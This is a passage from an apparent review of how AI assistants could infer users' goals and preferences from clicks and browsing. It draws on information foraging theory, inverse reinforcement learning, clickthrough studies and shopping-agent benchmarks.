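| Site is hard to read | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 minutes |

The site is twice as valuable to the owner in the last two rows as in the first, but an assistant that assumes reading is effortless and the rate elsewhere is 2 would infer mild interest in every case. Watching the owner leave the same site ten more times wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same departure. Watching what the owner does after the site changes might help. If a redesign made the site effortless to read, the owner in the last row would stay for four minutes, while the owner in the other two rows would still leave after two.

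A strong preference with noisy choices can also produce the same behaviour as a weaker preference with less noise. If you double both every link's scent and the noise parameter τ, SNIF-ACT's choice rule gives the same click probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for this kind of model, assuming the wrong amount of noise only rescales the inferred reward. The assistant would still rank the user's options correctly, but the inferred reward wouldn't show whether the user prefers one tent enough to pay another £20 for it.

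Rescaling is possible only if the model can adjust the rewards. The earlier tent calculation fixed the scents, so the wrong noise level can lead to the wrong goal there. Suppose a distracted buyer has a τ of 10, and so clicks the shop link 39% of the time, the repair guide 32% and the history of camping 29%. An assistant that assumes τ = 1 will treat each click on the repair guide as strong evidence for repair, since a careful buyer would rarely click it. After enough of these clicks, Bayes' rule will make the assistant almost certain that the buyer wants to mend a tent. Estimating τ from the buyer's own clicks would prevent this.

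A similar confusion arises between attention and preference. A link that one visitor in ten clicks may appeal slightly to everyone, or strongly to the few who scroll down far enough to see it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation that fits someone's behaviour is not enough to infer what they want. An assistant therefore can't rely on simplicity to rule out explanations that seem contrived.

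"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the person's preferences into behaviour, including all their biases. It assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the observer can pick any reward function and find a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. For example, three accounts of someone who opens a repair guide make the same predictions: the person wants a repair and chooses sensibly, wants to avoid a repair and always chooses the worst link for that purpose, or wants nothing and clicks that link regardless.

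Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account of a person by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, some absurd accounts are among the simplest. A program that describes the person's behaviour needs very little extra code to add "and they want nothing" or "and they want to do exactly what they do". Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little code, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one in which they want the opposite.

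A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to spell out the person's biases. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, and they don't need it to show that simplicity fails, since the reversed account is enough.

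Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The two call these normative assumptions. Information foraging theory contains one of them, that people tend to follow links that look likely to lead to what they want. Few would object to this assumption, which rules out a person who always picks the worst link.

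Foraging researchers also have data that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. Fu and Pirolli told their participants what to look for, so they could study search with a known goal. If the participants accepted that goal, these experiments test the planner separately from the reward. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to learning both the planner and the reward from clicks alone, but a much weaker objection to using an account of search tested this way. The account still has to apply to people pursuing their own goals.

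Some ambiguity about a person's goal remains even if the account of how people decide is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour in a single environment determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's current state (on the Web, roughly the page they are on). Suppose one reward function gives a shopper 5 points for reaching a reviews page and takes 5 away when they leave it. If the shopper values later rewards as much as immediate ones, the two amounts cancel out and the shopper makes the same clicks as someone who gets neither. Economists often remove this ambiguity by setting the value of one option, such as doing nothing, to zero, but they can't tell from the clicks whether that is true of the shopper.

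Observing people in varied settings can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments if people's actions have sufficiently different consequences across the observed ones. This holds even if the reward is still partly ambiguous.

### How wrong can the model of the user be?

No model of human decisions is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Some errors are certainly harmful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards using either the correct model of the bias or a standard model of noisy but rational choice. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to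 the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes the agent considered both will conclude that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can make the inferred goal very wrong. Their proof applies to actions that vary continuously, such as setting a price slider. Suppose a shopper sets the maximum price to £83.17, and the assistant's model of shoppers is almost perfect. It misses only that people who don't care about price often choose values extremely close to £83.17. This range is so narrow that the model is still very nearly right about shoppers' behaviour overall. But the assistant will interpret the setting as an ordinary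 budget, when it is actually overwhelming evidence that the shopper doesn't care about price. Hong and colleagues proved that, for any set of observed actions, some pattern of behaviour like this produces a very large error.

They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the odd behaviour has to occur at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under milder conditions they proved a reassuring result:

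expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. Improving the model lowers D, and halving D halves the limit on the error.

The result holds only if people's choices respond to rewards in a fairly orderly way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. The limit on the squared error can also be too loose to be useful. If D is 0.01, the limit is 0.04 when c is 0.5 but 20 when c is 0.001. When c is very small, quite different rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour,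 which is common on the Web.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled flying could place the pad too near the middle. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually changed the observer's model from near-perfect flying to this imitation. The error in the inferred location fell gradually as the model improved, with no sign that a nearly correct model could produce a terrible answer. This gradual fall is more informative than the small error at the end, which was inevitable because the model by then matched the players' behaviour.

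Skalse and Abate (2022) studied which errors in a model of behaviour still allow correct inferences when the observer has unlimited data. If the model assumes that people always choose the best action, any error can lead to a wrong inference. A noisy choice rule, the kind SNIF-ACT uses, is much more robust. If the observer only needs to know which behaviour would be best for the person, the rule gives the right answer whenever the person's best action is also their most likely one. To rank every possible course of action correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the level of noise.

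Satisficing can break the condition about the most likely action. In the earlier example, where the best link was at the bottom of the page, nearly all of SNIF-ACT 2.0's simulated users left without clicking anything. An observer who assumed they had considered the whole page would conclude that leaving suited them best.

Errors about how people value the future are more dangerous. Many models include a discount rate, which makes a reward count for less the longer the person has to wait for it. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the real one. In 2022 they had expected that a slightly wrong rate would lead to a similar reward function. Small errors about where the person's actions lead can have the same effect.

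A variation on the reviews page shows why. Suppose a shopper gets 990 points for reaching the page and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the later loss is worth 990 points now, which cancels the gain and leaves the shopper's behaviour unchanged. If each step reduces it by 2%, the loss is worth only 980, so the visit brings a net gain of 10. When other rewards are worth about one point, that is enough to make the shopper go well out of their way to see the reviews. The same reward function can therefore describe a shopper who is indifferent to the page or one who is very keen to see it, depending on the discount rate.

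Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for buying are very close together but lead to opposite decisions. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

However, Skalse and Abate's strongest results allow for almost any reward function, including ones with huge bonuses and penalties that nobody would attribute to a shopper. They accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the set still includes the true one. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number. An assistant that chooses between buying and repairing is closer to their case, so I expect small errors in its model to do limited harm, as long as the person's real goal is among those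 it considers.

An assistant may get no warning when its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method based on the wrong model of decisions can still give a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's.

People also change as they search. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors assumed people's behaviour stays fixed, and studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. A person new to a website takes wrong turns they'll avoid the following week, and an assistant could mistake the improvement for a change of goal. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), behaviour also only partly reveals how someone thinks the world works, which limits predictions about what they'll do in new situations. Someone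 who opens a tent shop's page may want a tent, or may wrongly believe the shop sells spare poles.

### What a decision to stop can reveal

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) studied people who gather evidence until they decide to stop and act. Each further look carries a penalty, and so does acting on a wrong conclusion. An observer wants to work out how much the person minds being wrong, and knows the correct answer and what the person decided, but not the evidence they saw.

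Their method needs the same person in at least two environments where mistakes have different costs. It asks whether there are any costs that would make the person's strategy in each environment at least as good as the strategies they used in the others. To see how this works, suppose the assistant also knows how long the tent owner usually searches before each kind of purchase, and how often they end up with the wrong item. Counting the cost of a mistake in minutes of searching gives these results:

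| Purchase | Average search | Wrong choices | Cost of a mistake, from pegs and tents only | Cost of a mistake, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 2 minutes | 20% | At most 26.7 minutes | At most 20 minutes |
| Pole | 4 minutes | 10% | – | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Tent | 6 minutes | 5% | At least 26.7 minutes | At least 40 minutes |

If a mistake with pegs adds L minutes, the owner's strategy takes 2 + 0.20L minutes on average. Searching as carefully as they do for a tent would take 6 + 0.05L minutes, so the shorter search is at least as good only if L is no more than 26.7. With only the peg searches, there would be no other strategy to compare, and any value of L would fit. Adding searches for poles narrows the ranges of values that fit. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy likewise find that observing more environments gives more precise estimates.

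Even so, the result is a set of possible costs, not a single value. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that inferring utilities should in general produce a set, because many utility functions explain the same choices equally well. An observer can still use the whole set to predict what the person will do next. For one type of problem, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also chose a single estimate from the set, which recovered the costs with up to 95% accuracy.

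The method can also show that no set of costs fits. If the owner spent seven minutes looking for a pole and still chose wrongly 10% of the time, their strategy for tents would have been quicker and more accurate. No cost of a mistake could explain that, so something in the assistant's model would have to be wrong.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest using their method to learn what online audiences like from the adverts and film thumbnails they click. But the method assumes that looking takes the same effort in every environment, and that the person interprets what they see equally well in each. Websites differ in both respects. If the peg shop's website is slow and confusing, the owner may give up early, and the assistant will conclude that they don't much mind having the wrong pegs.

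### Staying longer than the optimum

In foraging experiments, participants who collect rewards from patches that gradually run down often stay in each one longer than the simple optimum. An assistant that assumes people leave at the best moment would infer that they liked the patch more than they did.

*Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (Wolpe, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an online task of this kind with 350 young and older adults. The best policy was to leave every patch when its reward rate fell to 0.44 litres per second. An observer who assumed that participants had left at the best moment would infer that each patch was worth more to them than its real reward. The last column of the table shows how much more.

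| Patch | Best time to leave | Average overstay | Rate at departure | Apparent extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward, slow decline | 7.5 s | 2.6 s | 0.30 | 47% |
| Low reward, slow decline | 4.1 s | 1.6 s | 0.35 | 26% |
| High reward, fast decline | 3.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.27 | 63% |
| Low reward, fast decline | 2.05 s | 1.7 s | 0.25 | 76% |

The observer would overestimate the value of the worst patch the most. The size of the error would also depend on the player, since older adults, whose average age was 69, overstayed more than younger ones, and people with more symptoms of depression overstayed slightly less. An assistant that treated time on a page as a sign of interest could mistake the effects of a user's age or mood for a preference.

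Researchers disagree about why people overstay. Harhen and Bornstein (2023) argue in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* that it can be a sensible response to uncertainty. In their model, people learn what kinds of patches exist as they forage, and give less weight to future rewards when they are unsure what they'll find next. Participants adapted to changes in the task in ways that fit this model.

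In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) offer a different explanation. They reanalysed data from 68 people and eight rats using a model in which foragers decide at each moment, partly by chance, whether to leave. The forager knows exactly what the patch is yielding but gives it too much weight. This model reproduced average leaving times almost perfectly. The researchers also list rival explanations from earlier research, including impatience, risk aversion, and reluctance to abandon something after putting time into it.

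A model can fit the times at which people leave very well without showing why they stayed. The experimenters knew how much reward each patch gave, so they could tell that participants stayed longer than was good for their earnings. An assistant can't make the same check on the Web, because the value of a page to the reader is what it is trying to infer.

Overstaying may sometimes reflect a real preference. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that rats may stay for reasons other than food, such as the chance to learn about their surroundings. A shopper who lingers over tents may enjoy reading about them. An assistant also cannot correct for overstaying by subtracting a fixed amount of time, because the amount of overstaying varies. In one of the berry-picking experiments in *Research on re-searching*, people left close to the predicted moment and showed only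 some signs of overstaying.

A single departure is also weak evidence because people are inconsistent. In the tasks that Scholey and colleagues analysed, the time at which the same forager left the same kind of patch typically varied by 20% to 50% of the average. For people, the standard deviation was usually one to five seconds. In one task, the best time to leave a high-yield patch was only about 3.3 seconds later than for a medium-yield one. An observer who saw someone leave three seconds later than expected would have little idea whether the patch was better or the person was just slow to move on.

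### What shuffled search results add

Economists who study online shopping also have to separate preferences from the effort of searching. A travel company usually puts the hotels it expects people to like at the top of its website, where they are easiest to find. If the top hotel gets the most clicks, either its quality or its position could be the reason.

Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used data from Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. The same hotel appeared near the top for some people and further down for others, so Ursu could separate the effect of position from the hotel's appeal. Suppose hotel A gets clicks from 12% of visitors when it is first and 4% when it is tenth, while hotel B gets 6% and 2%. Moving from tenth to first triples a hotel's clicks, and A is twice as attractive as B in either position. If the site always put A first and B tenth,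 an observer would see only the 12% and the 2%, and might think A was six times as attractive.

Ursu found that a hotel's position strongly affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked. This suggests that a high position makes a hotel easier to consider without making people want it more. Ursu then modelled search as taking effort for each hotel inspected, and estimated that effort separately from people's preferences.

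Random ordering breaks the link between position and quality, which more data from the usual ranking would not do. But the estimates still depend on the model of search, and they describe shoppers in general. An assistant could use Ursu's results to allow for the effect of position, but it couldn't tell from a click on the top hotel how much that person liked it, because one person's visit includes only one ordering of the page.

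## Does a click show what a person wants, or only what looked promising?

People click a link before they see what is behind it, so a click is evidence of what they expected to find. What they find may be worth much less to them. On Expedia, for example, a high position brought a hotel more clicks but no more bookings per click. Expectations also depend on goals, and people may still be working out their goals as they browse.

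### Choosing on expected value

Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, explains that a forager's best choice is the option with the highest value for the effort it takes. But foragers often know neither the value nor the effort, so they go by scent and choose the option with the highest expected value for its expected effort.

The estimates are often too optimistic. In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) studied how well software developers predict the value and cost of their moves through source code. The developers overestimated the value of more than half of their choices and underestimated the cost of nearly 40%.

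These figures don't prove that developers are bad at forecasting. Suppose ten links are equally good, and a person is as likely to overrate each one as to underrate it. The link that looks best will be overrated in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, because the only exception is when the person underrates all ten. Real links differ in value, so the effect is weaker, but anyone who picks the most promising option should expect some disappointment.

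A click can show what a person wants even when the page disappoints them. If the tent owner opens "Mend any tent in minutes" and finds only adverts, the click is still good evidence that they wanted to mend a tent, but poor evidence that they valued the page. An assistant that took the click as approval would look for more pages like it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) models this difference by simulating users who know only a noisy approximation of each item's true utility, since users who already knew the true utility would not need recommendations.

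Foraging behaviour can also reflect small differences between goals. In *To fix or to learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015), about half of the 11 participants had to fix a bug, and the rest had to learn enough about it to help someone else fix it. The two groups went to different types of patch, looked for different types of information and succeeded with different tactics. This is encouraging for goal inference, but the sample was small, and finding a difference between two groups is easier than telling which task one person has.

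### How the order of results affects clicks

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as the students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. In a second study, the researchers swapped the top two results for some participants and reversed the whole page for others, and none of the participants suspected anything. Judges who hadn't taken part ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

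The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more. The table combines the normal and swapped pages from the second study where a student clicked exactly one of the two results. It leaves out pages where the judges rated the two results equal.

| Result the judges preferred | Student clicked the top result | Student clicked the second result |
|---|---|---|
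| Top | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the better result 94% of the time when it was on top and 38% of the time when it was second. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. Such trust can be sensible, since a good search engine's ranking is a cue to what lies behind a link. But a model like SNIF-ACT calculates scent only from words, so it leaves this cue out. A designer who added it would have to keep the estimate of users' trust up to date, because trust can change. A later eye-tracking study is titled *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

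Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. When the page was in reverse order, students clicked on results that the judges had ranked worse, at 3.27 on average compared with 2.67 on the other pages (1 is the best). A click may therefore mean only that the alternatives were poor. SNIF-ACT's choice rule already allows for this.

Joachims and colleagues got more reliable information by comparing clicked results with skipped ones. They assumed that a clicked result looked better than any unclicked result above it, which the person had probably seen. If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5, then 3 looked better than 2, and 5 looked better than both 2 and 4. The click on 1 gives no comparison, because there was nothing above it.

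In the first study, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The comparisons did just as well on the reversed pages, at 83.0%. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues found that such comparisons also work across a series of reworded queries.

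For the second study, the judges also rated the pages behind the links. The comparisons agreed with their ratings of the summaries 83.1% of the time and with their ratings of the pages 78.2% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is compatible with the developers being disappointed by their choices more than half the time, because people can overestimate every page and still rank them correctly. Clicks are better evidence of which page was more useful than of how useful either page was.

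The eye-tracking data could also help an assistant estimate which links a person saw. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. They had looked at the result just below the clicked one only about half the time. These figures come from one university's students and a plain list of ten results without adverts, so they wouldn't apply directly to a shop or a modern results page.

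### When someone else writes the cues

A site designer or advertiser can change what people click without changing what they want. On the earlier page with three links, "Tents and spare parts" had a scent of 3 for a buyer and 2 for someone with a broken pole. Suppose the shop rewords the link as "Tents and everything you need to fix one", which raises its scent to 4 for the person with the broken pole and leaves it at 3 for the buyer. With τ = 1, the share of people with broken poles who click it rises from 26% to 72%.

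A foraging model handles misleading link wording better than a simple list of visited pages does, provided it has the new wording. Because the link now attracts both groups, a click would raise the model's probability of "buy" only from 50% to 54%. An assistant that still used the old wording would put it at 76%. Misleading wording therefore distorts conclusions about whether a page was good more than it distorts conclusions about the goal.

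Cues that attract people whatever their goal are harder to handle. Suppose the site changes "A history of camping" to "You won't believe what campers used to sleep in", and this adds 3 to the link's appeal for everyone. In the earlier example, a click on the old link raised the probability of "something else" from 10% to 49%. With the new headline, the correct figure is about 8%, because many buyers and repairers now click it too. A program that measures scent from word associations would probably miss the headline's appeal and would certainly miss the appeal of a striking photograph.

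Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, include such cues in a mathematical model. A person scans a set of previews, such as video thumbnails, and takes the first that triggers an impulse. They consider which item is worth their time, or whether to leave, only if none does. If each preview has a one in ten chance of triggering an impulse, a set of three will trigger one 27% of the time and a set of ten 65%. So a designer can get more impulsive clicks just by showing more previews.

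### Consuming more than you want

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a website to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host assumes the guest likes crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

In the basic model, a person consumes a stream of items such as posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that they would, on reflection, like more. Separately, there is a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to carry on, and then they take the next one without considering whether to leave. An item is worth v on average while they still want more and nothing after that. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever they could have done instead. The averages for a visit are:

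- Items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items the person wanted, and the part with p covers the extra ones. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so the person wants two items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to put down:

| Chance of an impulse to continue (p) | Items consumed | Net benefit |
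|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the person expects a visit to do them more harm than good, so they stay away. A designer who looked only at visit length would think the site was improving until its users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the content that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no net benefit.

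On a site with no impulsive pull, where q is 0.8, users also consume five items on average, but their net benefit is 10, ten times what users get from the site in the third row. The average visit is equally long on both sites, so an assistant that treated a long stay as a sign of a valuable patch would make the same mistake as the host.

Long visits can bring little benefit for reasons other than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This may be a more common problem than impulse for people searching for information, because a tent owner who watches six videos about poles is probably not acting on impulse.

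Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit their theoretical model to records of real users. They also choose to treat a person's reflective preferences as the real ones. Some people would object that an evening of silly videos can be what they want. The model allows for this, because content with a strong impulsive pull may also have a high v, and raising both together can make the user better off up to a point.

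### Signs that a visit was worthwhile

In this model, people think before deciding whether to visit a site, even if impulse then keeps them there. Whether they return is therefore better evidence of benefit than how long they stay. If a change to a site leads to longer visits from fewer people, its content has probably become harder to stop viewing and less worthwhile. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes a similar assumption about return visits. In its model, a person's rate of use rises when the content's value to them is above a certain threshold and falls when it is below.

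Return visits are a useful sign for a news feed, but much less useful for a single task. A tent owner who mends the pole has no reason to open the repair guide again, while one who opens it three times may be struggling to follow it. People also return out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model, although they note that it may play a major role in overconsumption.

Another clue is how people respond to a suggested break. It should make little difference to someone who still wants more, but it gives someone who is continuing on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably staying against their better judgement. It's also a bad sign if more users start adding break reminders to their own feeds.

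Studies of reading time have had mixed results. Joachims and colleagues describe one earlier study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and another in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate relevance. A third found that the total time people spent with a search engine, together with their number of clicks, indicated how satisfied they were.

A site's owner can also ask people how satisfied they were, or how long they had meant to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of these answers to work out whether longer visits are a good sign on that site and, if they are, relying on the much larger record of behaviour. That would suit a company with millions of users. An assistant with one user would instead need to look at what the person does next. If the tent owner stops searching for poles and books a campsite, the last page they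 read probably helped.

### Goals that change during the search

SNIF-ACT's fixed goal conflicts with Bates's berry-picking account, in which people's needs shift as they read. In that account, people also meet their needs bit by bit from what they find along the way, not from a final set of documents. If Bates is right, there is no special reason to think the last page in a session is what the person wanted, and it should not get the most weight, as it does in IUNIS.

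Hearst describes a 1993 study in which O'Day and Jeffries interviewed 15 business analysts and found that the results of one search tended to trigger new goals. The analysts carried the context of earlier searches into later ones, and most of the value came from what they learned along the way. They changed direction when, for instance, they found an interesting new angle or something that contradicted their expectations. A program that calculates scent only for the old goal can't predict such a change.

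Kuhlthau's research, published in 1991, included a field study of 385 library users, mostly students writing term papers. They began with a vague topic and went through a confusing period of exploration in which they couldn't express what they needed. Some then settled on a focus, but half never showed evidence of finding one. Nobody could have inferred a precise goal from the searches of students who didn't have one. But such projects take months, and people looking up the price of a tent usually know what they are trying to find out.

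### Preferences people haven't formed yet

Even a shopper with a clear goal may have no opinion on many of the details. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents wrongly treat people as experts who could state all their preferences if asked. Their model of the user, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics:

- **Search features** are ones people can already state a preference about, such as price or size.
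- **Experience features** are ones people can judge only after seeing examples. A shopper may not know which neckline they like until they have looked at a few.
- **Credence features** are ones people need an explanation to judge, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. When asked about each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Every feature except gender fell into different categories for different people, so a designer can't know in advance which features will need explaining.

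The study offered help at every question, which may have encouraged people to ask for it. It also counted any stated preference as a success, including ones people may have made up on the spot. Still, its results are a problem for anyone who infers preferences from clicks. Someone who has never seen a tunnel tent may click on one just to find out what it is, and an assistant shouldn't record that click as a preference for tunnel tents.

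Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The highest success rates were 56% on clothes, by GPT-5.2, and 46% on films and 20% on books, both by GPT-4.1 mini.

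The agents were good at finding items when they knew what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them in up to five turns of conversation. Unformed preferences explain only part of such drops. When the simulated shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, GPT-5.2 scored only 57.0%, and its score fell to 27.7% when the shoppers needed examples or explanations for some features. None of the five agents explained technical features without being asked.

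Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models the shopper's past ratings, but this didn't solve the problem. They describe the gains as minimal, though in their published results both models scored lower with the ratings than without them in all three domains.

All five models are older than today's best, which would probably score higher. A language model plays the shopper, and the program that interprets the agent's questions gets only 74% of them right, so errors in the simulation may have caused some of the failures. In other ways CoShop is easier than real shopping. The target is fixed from the start, and the shopper's preferences are the target's features, which the shopper discovers one by one and never revises. A real shopper might form different preferences depending on which examples they saw first.

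### Treating the goal as a hidden state

A defender of foraging models could reply that the models don't need a fixed goal. A designer can treat the goal as a hidden state that may change after every click, as in the earlier example where a buyer had a 10% chance of becoming a repairer. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* gives this reply some support, since its model predicted well even though the code and the programmers' goals were both changing.

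An assistant can detect a change of goal sooner if its model allows for one. Suppose ten clicks in a row each favour buying by 3 to 1, and then the person starts clicking links that favour repair by the same amount. Repair becomes the more likely goal after two of these clicks if the model includes a 10% chance of change between clicks, and after eleven if it treats the goal as fixed.

Allowing for changes of goal lowers the assistant's confidence. If the goal is fixed, five clicks that each favour buying by 3 to 1 raise the probability that the person wants to buy from 50% to 99.6%. If there is a 10% chance that the goal changes between clicks, the probability can't go above about 95%, however many such clicks there are. With a 30% chance, it can't go above 84%. If goals change often, the assistant has to rely on the last few clicks, and these may not be enough to justify acting.

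Learning which goals people move between also takes far more data. A list of 20 goals has 380 possible changes from one to another. If the chance of each change depends on what the person has just read, as the berry-picking account implies, ten kinds of page would raise that number to 3,800. Collecting the data also requires asking people repeatedly what their goal is as they browse. If the 13,149 intentions that volunteers typed in for the earlier phone study were spread evenly, they would provide about 35 examples of each of the 380 changes, but only three or four of each of the 3,800.

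A designer could need less data by assuming that people tend to move to goals related to what they have just read, and using scent to measure how closely a goal is related to that text. Someone reading about broken poles would then be more likely to start looking for spare poles than for a sleeping bag. The assumption fits the theory, but it would need testing on people who report their goals as they search.

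Unformed preferences are harder to include because the hidden state would also have to record which features the person has a view on. With ten features, that gives 1,024 combinations. Treating each feature separately would make the calculation manageable, but clicks might still not show which preferences are formed. A shopper who has never heard of waterproof ratings may click on the same tents as one who knows about them but only camps in dry weather, though only the first would be glad of an explanation.

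## What must an agentic assistant infer, and how well do current ones do it?

To act for someone, such as by booking a trip, an assistant has to infer what they won't accept, what they would give up to get something better, and what it may do without asking, as well as what they are looking for. Researchers have mostly tested whether agents can infer standing preferences from past browsing. The two main tests both used browsing histories much tidier than real ones. In one, the best agent that had to find the preference for itself completed about one task in six. In the other, the best agent completed about three in five of the tasks that needed only one website.

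### What booking a trip requires

Suppose a person spends an evening looking at flights to Lisbon and hotels there, then tells the assistant to book the trip. They are going to their sister's wedding but haven't mentioned it.

| What the assistant must know | Example | Could a browsing trail hold it? | Does a foraging model represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Being in Lisbon for a wedding on Saturday | Partly: the city and dates, but perhaps not the wedding | Only the information need |
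| Firm constraints | Arrive by Friday night and spend at most £500 | Sometimes, as a filter or a typed limit | No |
| Trade-offs | Would pay £60 more to avoid changing planes | Weakly, in the options opened and passed over | Only between the value of information and the effort of getting it |
| Standing preferences | Avoids night flights | Yes, as a pattern over many trips | No, though they could inform the prior |
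| Authorised actions | May hold a seat but must ask before paying | No | No |
| How sure it is | 80% sure of the dates | No, the assistant has to calculate it | Yes, once inverted, for the goals on its list |

Information scent handles firm constraints badly because it is a sum. In SNIF-ACT, a link's good match to the goal in one respect can make up for a poor match in another. But a hotel that is full on Friday is no use to someone who needs a room that night, however charming it is. The browsing trail doesn't reliably show which constraints are firm either, since a person who sets a price filter at £500 might happily pay £510 for a direct flight.

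Clicks give some evidence about trade-offs. If the person opens a direct flight for £240 and passes over a £190 flight with a change, they may be willing to pay at least £50 to avoid changing planes. But that assumes they saw the cheaper flight, and that they opened the more expensive one because they preferred it, not out of curiosity.

Permission is different from all of these, because an assistant could correctly infer everything its user wants and still lack permission to act on it. For example, someone who has bought ten flights online has shown that they are willing to pay for flights themselves, but not that an assistant may buy one for them.

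Standing preferences also have to give way to instructions, so *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) handles the two separately. A small program on the user's device counts how often each service has satisfied the user and picks the one with the best record. A language model checks whether the request names a different service, which then takes priority. If the user was happy with eight of ten bookings on one airline's site and one of four on another's, the program would favour the first by about 76% to 24%. A more elaborate version also tracks how uncertain its estimates are for services it has rarely tried. The method chose services more accurately than agents that relied entirely on a language model with a memory, but Gan and colleagues tested it on simulated users. It also learns from feedback on the assistant's choices, which is much more direct evidence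 than a click.

### Applying a preference from past sessions

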